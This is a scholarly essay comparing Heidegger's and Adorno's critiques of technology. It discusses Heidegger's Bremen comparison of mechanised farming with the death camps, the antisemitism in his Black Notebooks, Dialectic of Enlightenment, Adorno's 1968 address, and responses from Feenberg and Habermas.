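In the published essay, Heidegger says that agriculture is now "the mechanized food industry". When he gave the lecture in Bremen in December 1949, he went on in the same sentence to call mechanised agriculture "in essence the same" as the production of corpses in gas chambers and extermination camps, the starving of whole countries and the production of hydrogen bombs (*Bremen and Freiburg Lectures*, English text, 2012). The lecture appeared in its original form only in 1994, after Adorno's death. Heinly and Gordon discussed the history of the passage in an exchange of letters in the *New York Review of Books*, but nobody has established why Heidegger left the comparison out of the essay.

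Heidegger's defenders stress the words "in essence". The philosopher Mahon O'Brien argues that Heidegger did not treat farming and genocide as morally equal, and meant only that the same way of revealing underlies both. Babich points out that Heidegger distinguished between "the same" and "the identical", and quotes a passage from the next Bremen lecture in which Heidegger asks of the people killed in the camps, "Do they die?" He answers that they become stock for the production of corpses and lose even a death of their own. The passage is close to Adorno's remark that people in the camps died as specimens, and it is hard to read as indifference.

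The defence rules out the crudest reading of Heidegger, but his account of technology still has a problem. If a combine harvester and a gas chamber have the same essence, that essence leaves out what matters most about them. Gordon objects that Heidegger's phrase "fabrication of corpses" avoids the word murder and mentions no murderers, and that industrial farming keeps alive millions of people who would otherwise starve.

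Three volumes of the Black Notebooks, Heidegger's philosophical notebooks, came out in 2014, covering 1931 to 1941. In *Martin Heidegger's Anti-Semitism*, Fuchs (2015) examines passages from 1939 to 1941 in which Heidegger credits Jews with a special gift for calculation, connects their supposed rise in power with the spread of an empty rationality, and writes of "world Jewry" as uprooting everything from Being. Fuchs argues that Heidegger's technology essay describes enframing without explaining what causes it, because Heidegger ignores capital and the state. He finds the "missing link" in the notebooks, where he says Heidegger blamed the Jews. Fuchs recommends that scholars of media and technology abandon Heidegger.

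Heidegger's son Hermann replied that the remarks about Jews take up only three of 1,250 pages, and that his father was critical of "world Jewry" but not an antisemite. This is no defence because, as Fuchs notes, the term "world Jewry" itself turns Jews into a single worldwide power. The media scholars David Gunkel and Paul Taylor argue that nothing in Heidegger's philosophy is innately fascist, and that the philosophy helps explain the role of technology in the camps. Thomson says that Heidegger consistently opposed the Nazis' biological view of human beings. Gordon, however, cites a note in which Heidegger traces racial breeding to technological "machination". In it Heidegger also says that Jews themselves live by the principle of race, and so makes the victims representatives of the logic that destroyed them.

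According to Thomson, Heidegger regarded his critique of technology as a philosophical repudiation of Nazism. But he objected to the regime partly because he found it too modern, and in his notebooks he hoped for a "spiritual National Socialism". In 1953, the year of his Munich lecture on technology, he published a lecture course from 1935 in which he spoke of the "inner truth and greatness" of the Nazi movement. The published text has a parenthesis identifying this with the encounter between global technology and modern man. One of his editors suspects that Heidegger added it for publication.

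Fuchs therefore has good evidence that Heidegger joined his critique of calculation to antisemitism. The claim about a missing link goes further than the evidence. In the notebooks, Heidegger says that Western metaphysics came first and allowed the empty rationality he attributes to Jews to spread. In the essay, he denies that human beings brought enframing about, so on his own theory Jews could not have caused it. Fuchs also acknowledges that only the later notebooks could show whether Heidegger still wrote such things when he composed the essay. But Heidegger never examined which people and institutions, such as firms, ministries and armies, do the ordering he describes, and in the notebooks he offered an antisemitic fantasy instead.

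## How does Adorno's account of technology differ, and how do scholars compare the two?

Adorno did ask which people and institutions do the ordering that Heidegger describes. His longest answer, which begins with Homer, is *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (Horkheimer and Adorno, 1947). He and Horkheimer wrote it during the Second World War to explain why humanity was sinking into a new barbarism instead of entering a truly human state. By "enlightenment" they mean the whole advance of thought by which people have tried to free themselves from fear and become masters of the world, not just the eighteenth-century movement.

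### From Odysseus to the factory

The book's two main theses are that myth is already enlightenment and that enlightenment turns back into myth. People who perform a ritual to bring rain are already trying to influence nature, and a story about the god who sends the rain already explains why it falls. Sacrifice also prepares the way for science, because it lets one creature stand in for another. When a hind is sacrificed in place of a daughter, that particular hind still matters, whereas in a laboratory any rabbit will do because it counts only as a specimen. According to the second thesis, once people stop believing in gods, they treat "the facts", including those society has produced, as something they can only adapt to, much as their ancestors treated fate.

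Horkheimer and Adorno call technology the essence of the knowledge that Francis Bacon (1561–1626) hoped would give humanity command over nature. They add that people also want to learn from nature how to dominate other people. Their reason is that mastering nature requires people first to master themselves, by suppressing every impulse that distracts them from survival, and that people under orders do most of the work.

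They illustrate this with the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. Odysseus plugs his men's ears with wax and orders them to row. He wants to hear the song himself, so he has them tie him to the mast, and tighter still as the song grows more tempting. The rowers know that the song is dangerous but not that it is beautiful. Horkheimer and Adorno compare them to modern workers, who must look straight ahead and ignore distractions. Odysseus, a landowner with others to work for him, hears the beauty but cannot act on it. He listens without moving, like a later concert audience. The ship gets past, so the mastery of nature succeeds, but it leaves both Odysseus and the rowers unfree.

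An allegory cannot establish how domination began, and this one is awkward for Adorno. He accused Heidegger of mistaking the troubles of one society for features of human existence, yet he and Horkheimer find the prototype of the bourgeois individual in the Odyssey, a Greek epic more than 2,500 years old. If people began to dominate one another when they first learned to resist temptation, domination cannot have originated in capitalism. Horkheimer and Adorno could reply that Homer's world already had owners and labourers, and that domination has changed its form ever since, but the cause they propose is still almost as old and as general as Heidegger's.

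They write, however, that the obstacle to a better life is a social context that makes people blind, not "unfettered technology as such". Their best example is the step from the telephone to the radio. Both people on a telephone line can speak, but radio made everyone a listener to the same programmes, with no means of reply. They attribute such effects to technology's role in the economy, not to any law of its own. They even see some hope in machinery, because although rulers use machines to control people, anyone can learn to work one, and this counts against reserving the benefits for a few.

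### The 1968 address

Adorno stated this view more directly near the end of his life, in "Late Capitalism or Industrial Society?" (Adorno, 1968), his address as outgoing chair of the German Society for Sociology. Many sociologists thought technology had changed the world so thoroughly that "capitalism" was no longer a useful word. Adorno answered with Marx's distinction between the forces and relations of production. The forces are the machines, skills and knowledge with which a society makes things, and the relations determine who owns and directs those forces, and for what purpose. He argued that the society of 1968 was industrial in its forces of production but still capitalist in its relations of production, because it produced for profit.

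Adorno warned critics against blaming technology itself, which he called a kind of "theoretical machine-breaking". In *Is Marx Obsolete?*, another English version of the address, he says "it is not technology that is fatal" but the way it gets "matted together" with the social relations around it. He argued that the wish for profit and control determines which devices people develop. Weapons had therefore become the model for new technology, while possibilities less tied to domination, centralisation and violence against nature had withered. He thought some of these might have repaired damage done by technology. He also said that nobody, even in the poorest countries, needed to go hungry any more.

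Adorno gives no figures for his claim about hunger. More importantly, he says that profit has held back gentler machines but gives no example of one.

Adorno also recalled what he and Horkheimer had called the "technological veil". Technology serves as ideology when it makes a social arrangement look like a technical necessity. For example, a foreman might say that the machine requires the assembly line to run at a certain speed, even though the speed depends on what the firm wants to earn and what the workers will put up with.

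### The power plant on the Rhine

Adorno did not use Heidegger's example of the hydroelectric plant, but his own account is easy to apply to it. For Heidegger, the plant belongs to a way of revealing in which the river counts as a supplier of water power, whoever owns the plant. Adorno would ask who owned it, who had decided to dam the river and where the electricity went. The same electricity can run an arms factory or shorten the working day. He would not have considered the dam harmless, since he thought technology could do without violence against nature.

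Adorno could have answered Heidegger's contrast between the dammed Rhine and Hölderlin's hymn with the image of Odysseus tied to the mast. An engineer who dams the river all week and reads the hymn on Sunday may be deeply moved, but his reading changes nothing about the river.

The two men still describe much the same world. Deines reports that the political theorist Fred Dallmayr finds that both see modernity as an age of instrumental reason, reification and growing technical organisation. Weider (2021), in *Technikkritik und instrumentelle Rationalität*, a bachelor's thesis from Munich, compares Heidegger with Horkheimer instead. The comparison bears on Adorno too, because Horkheimer admitted that he could hardly tell which ideas in his critique of instrumental reason were his own and which Adorno's. Weider argues that when Heidegger says things are disappearing and Horkheimer says everything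 is turning into a thing, both mean that the world shrinks to material ready for industry. This describes the result fairly, but the Rhine example shows how much they disagree about the cause.

### Does enframing hide who is responsible?

Adorno seems never to have discussed Heidegger's technology essay, so his readers have had to decide whether his charge that Heidegger disguises social conditions also applies to enframing. Aşkın and Durgun (2011), in *Heidegger ve Adorno'nun Perspektifinden Teknik Kavramının Değerlendirilmesi*, think it does. They say Heidegger overlooked the use of technology for social and political control. He wrote about people's relation to their tools, but not about workers who have lost control of their work and its products.

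The forester, whom they also mention, is a partial exception, since he takes his orders from a profit-seeking industry. In the rest of the essay, Heidegger makes enframing the subject of verbs that would normally belong to companies and governments ("order", "challenge", "set upon"). To that extent, Adorno's charge of ideology applies here too. His charge about language fits less well, because Heidegger argues at length for his use of *Gestell*, whereas nobody argued for the solemnity of "encounter". "Destining" and "the saving power" are closer to what Adorno meant by jargon.

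A Heideggerian can answthat explanations in terms of profit presuppose the view of nature they are meant to explain. A company can work out the most profitable use of a river only if people already regard the river as so many kilowatt-hours. The plant's owners and the union may disagree about wages, but they share this view of the river. In *Heidegger and Marcuse*, Feenberg explains that for Heidegger the view of technology as a means to human ends is itself a product of modernity, and so cannot explain why modernity's promise has gone wrong. Mario Wenning's contribution to the 2008 volume that Deines reviewed adds support by drawing from Heidegger the reminder that critics of society also belong to a tradition, which they can never fully understand or justify.

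The Soviet case seems to support Heidegger here. The Soviet Union had abolished private ownership of industry, yet it too built giant dams, and Adorno conceded that industrial labour had become the model for society under every political system. He attributed this to the pressure on a poor country to raise production quickly, which led to dictatorial management. Feenberg gives a better explanation in *Critical Constructivism*, which is that the Soviets adopted machines and management methods from Western firms, including the control over workers that those firms had built into them. If that is right, capitalist technology can outlast capitalist ownership, and explaining this doesn't require Heidegger's history of Being.

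Horkheimer and Adorno also have a reply to the claim that calculation comes first, because they trace the calculating outlook back to command and trade. A landowner can look at a field from a distance because others are working in it, and a market makes unlike things comparable by giving them all a price. Each side therefore claims to explain the other's starting point. Command and trade cannot be the whole explanation, since the ancient world had plenty of both and never developed modern industry. But historians can at least find out whether a society had them, and how much, while Heidegger offers no comparable way to check for enframing.

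Heidegger's defenders can also draw an argument from Adorno. In the 1968 address, Adorno says that one looks in vain for the true beneficiaries of the system, which dominates even the people who administer it and confronts everyone like fate in a myth. This sounds almost as anonymous as enframing. Feenberg's reading of Marx suggests how the two still differ. Marx also regarded the capitalist as the agent of an impersonal structure, but he could explain how the structure works. A firm that fails to cut its costs loses to its competitors and disappears. Heidegger may be right that calculation goes deeper than profit, but he describes no such mechanism, and without one it is hard to see why his readers should accept that enframing is not a human doing.

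### Did either of them want to go back?

Delanty and Harris (2021), in *Critical theory and the question of technology*, see two main differences between the Frankfurt School and conservative critics of technology, among whom they place Heidegger. The Frankfurt thinkers connected technology closely with capitalism and felt no nostalgia for a time before it. *Dialectic of Enlightenment* supports this reading. In it, Horkheimer and Adorno say they want to fulfil the hopes of the past rather than conserve the past, and they mock "the alleged authenticity of the archaic" seventeen years before *The Jargon* came out.

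Adorno also had reservations about new technology. Walter Benjamin had hoped that film and photography would free art from its aura, and so from the authority of tradition. According to Delanty and Harris, Adorno replied that Benjamin had underestimated the entertainment business, which could use the same techniques to produce a false authenticity. In both his criticism of technology and his book on Heidegger's language, Adorno thought that modern society had destroyed the old sources of aura and was manufacturing a substitute.

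The charge of nostalgia against Heidegger is less clear-cut than Delanty and Harris suggest. Weider quotes him as saying that we can never return to the Greek way of speaking or simply adopt it. Feenberg finds plenty of nostalgia in Heidegger's idealised picture of antiquity but agrees that he never proposed going back. The nostalgia is in his examples, where he always presents a silver chalice and an old wooden bridge more favourably than a power station. Horkheimer also looked back, contrasting modern reason with an older "objective reason", which philosophers from Plato to the German idealists had claimed could judge ends as well as means. But he thought its decline was historically necessary.

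Jürgen Habermas, the leading figure of the Frankfurt School's second generation, took the charge of nostalgia further. According to *Heidegger, Critical Theory, and the Critique of Technology* (2019), a chapter in the *Cambridge History of Philosophy, 1945–2015*, he regards conservatism as built into phenomenology. In his view, phenomenologists believe that people flourish only in a world of shared customs that nobody may challenge. This description fits the Heidegger who sat in silence with Black Forest farmers, but it fits the technology essay less well, since he hopes there for a way of revealing that does not yet exist.

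### Who could change anything, and how?

Heidegger denied that any group of people could end enframing. In Adorno's theory, people can change their society because they made it, but in practice he was hardly more hopeful than Heidegger. When he looked in 1968 for people who might change society, he found that workers no longer thought of themselves as a class, and he saw signs of resistance only among some of the young.

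Their remedies are also surprisingly close. Horkheimer and Adorno recommend a "remembrance of nature within the subject", by which they mean that thinking should recognise that it is part of nature and that its mastery over the rest is a form of power. The philosopher Ute Guzzoni, whose essay Deines also reviews, finds in both Adorno and Heidegger an attitude of patience and releasement, in which one tries to take in what is particular about things rather than rushing to impose concepts on them. For Adorno, this would mean attending to the non-identical, whatever in a thing its concept leaves out. But he did not think this attitude was enough, because patience with things does not feed anyone and he believed that the means of feeding everyone already existed.

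Some scholars would combine the two accounts. Babich calls for a closer integration of Heidegger's thinking with critical theory, and Weider argues that Heidegger is weak on moral and social questions and Horkheimer on metaphysical ones. Weider's test case is climate change. A follower of Horkheimer would ask whether capitalism can be reconciled with protecting the climate, and a follower of Heidegger would ask whether people who think about nature only in degrees and thresholds have understood what they are trying to save. Both questions are good, but asking both does not settle whether capitalism or this way of thinking about nature is the more fundamental cause, which a government with limited time would have to know.

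Habermas raised a difficulty for both men in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985). If reason has become entirely an instrument of domination, a critic who says so is using the same instrument and has no standard by which to condemn anything. Horkheimer and Adorno had seen the problem. They say in their preface that freedom is inseparable from enlightened thinking, admit that they are assuming this, and promise to prepare a positive concept of enlightenment, which they never worked out. Heidegger avoids the contradiction by contrasting thinking with calculation, but he gives readers no way to tell when such thinking has gone wrong.

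Habermas's own solution was to separate the reason people use to reach an understanding with each other from the reason they use to control things. In a 1968 essay he assigned technology to the second kind and treated it as more or less neutral as long as it stayed there. Delanty and Harris object that this places technology outside social life, a view they consider thoroughly outdated now that so much of social life takes place on technical platforms.

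Feenberg objects that both Heidegger and Adorno paid too little attention to particular devices. Aşkın and Durgun report that he calls both of them technophobic and finds theories on so large a scale unconvincing. In his own work, he starts from Heidegger's example of the silver chalice. The silver came from a mine, which treats the earth as raw material just as a power station treats a river. Modern engineers also have to meet ethical and aesthetic standards. Feenberg concludes that every technique, ancient or modern, both strips materials from their surroundings and fits the product into a society. The balance between the two depends partly on design, which people can debate and change. For example, machines that take over a craftsman's skill make workers cheaper to employ and let managers set the pace. A firm that answered to its workers might have ordered different machines.

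The complaint is only partly fair to Adorno, who distinguished the telephone from the radio by whether a listener can answer back. But he did not ask what a radio that allowed replies would have looked like, or who had prevented it. The complaint is a more serious problem for Heidegger. If the people living along the Rhine forced the power company to build a fish pass and leave more water in the river, Feenberg would count this as a real change in the technology. On Heidegger's account, the river would still be standing-reserve, and the salmon would become another resource for the company to manage.
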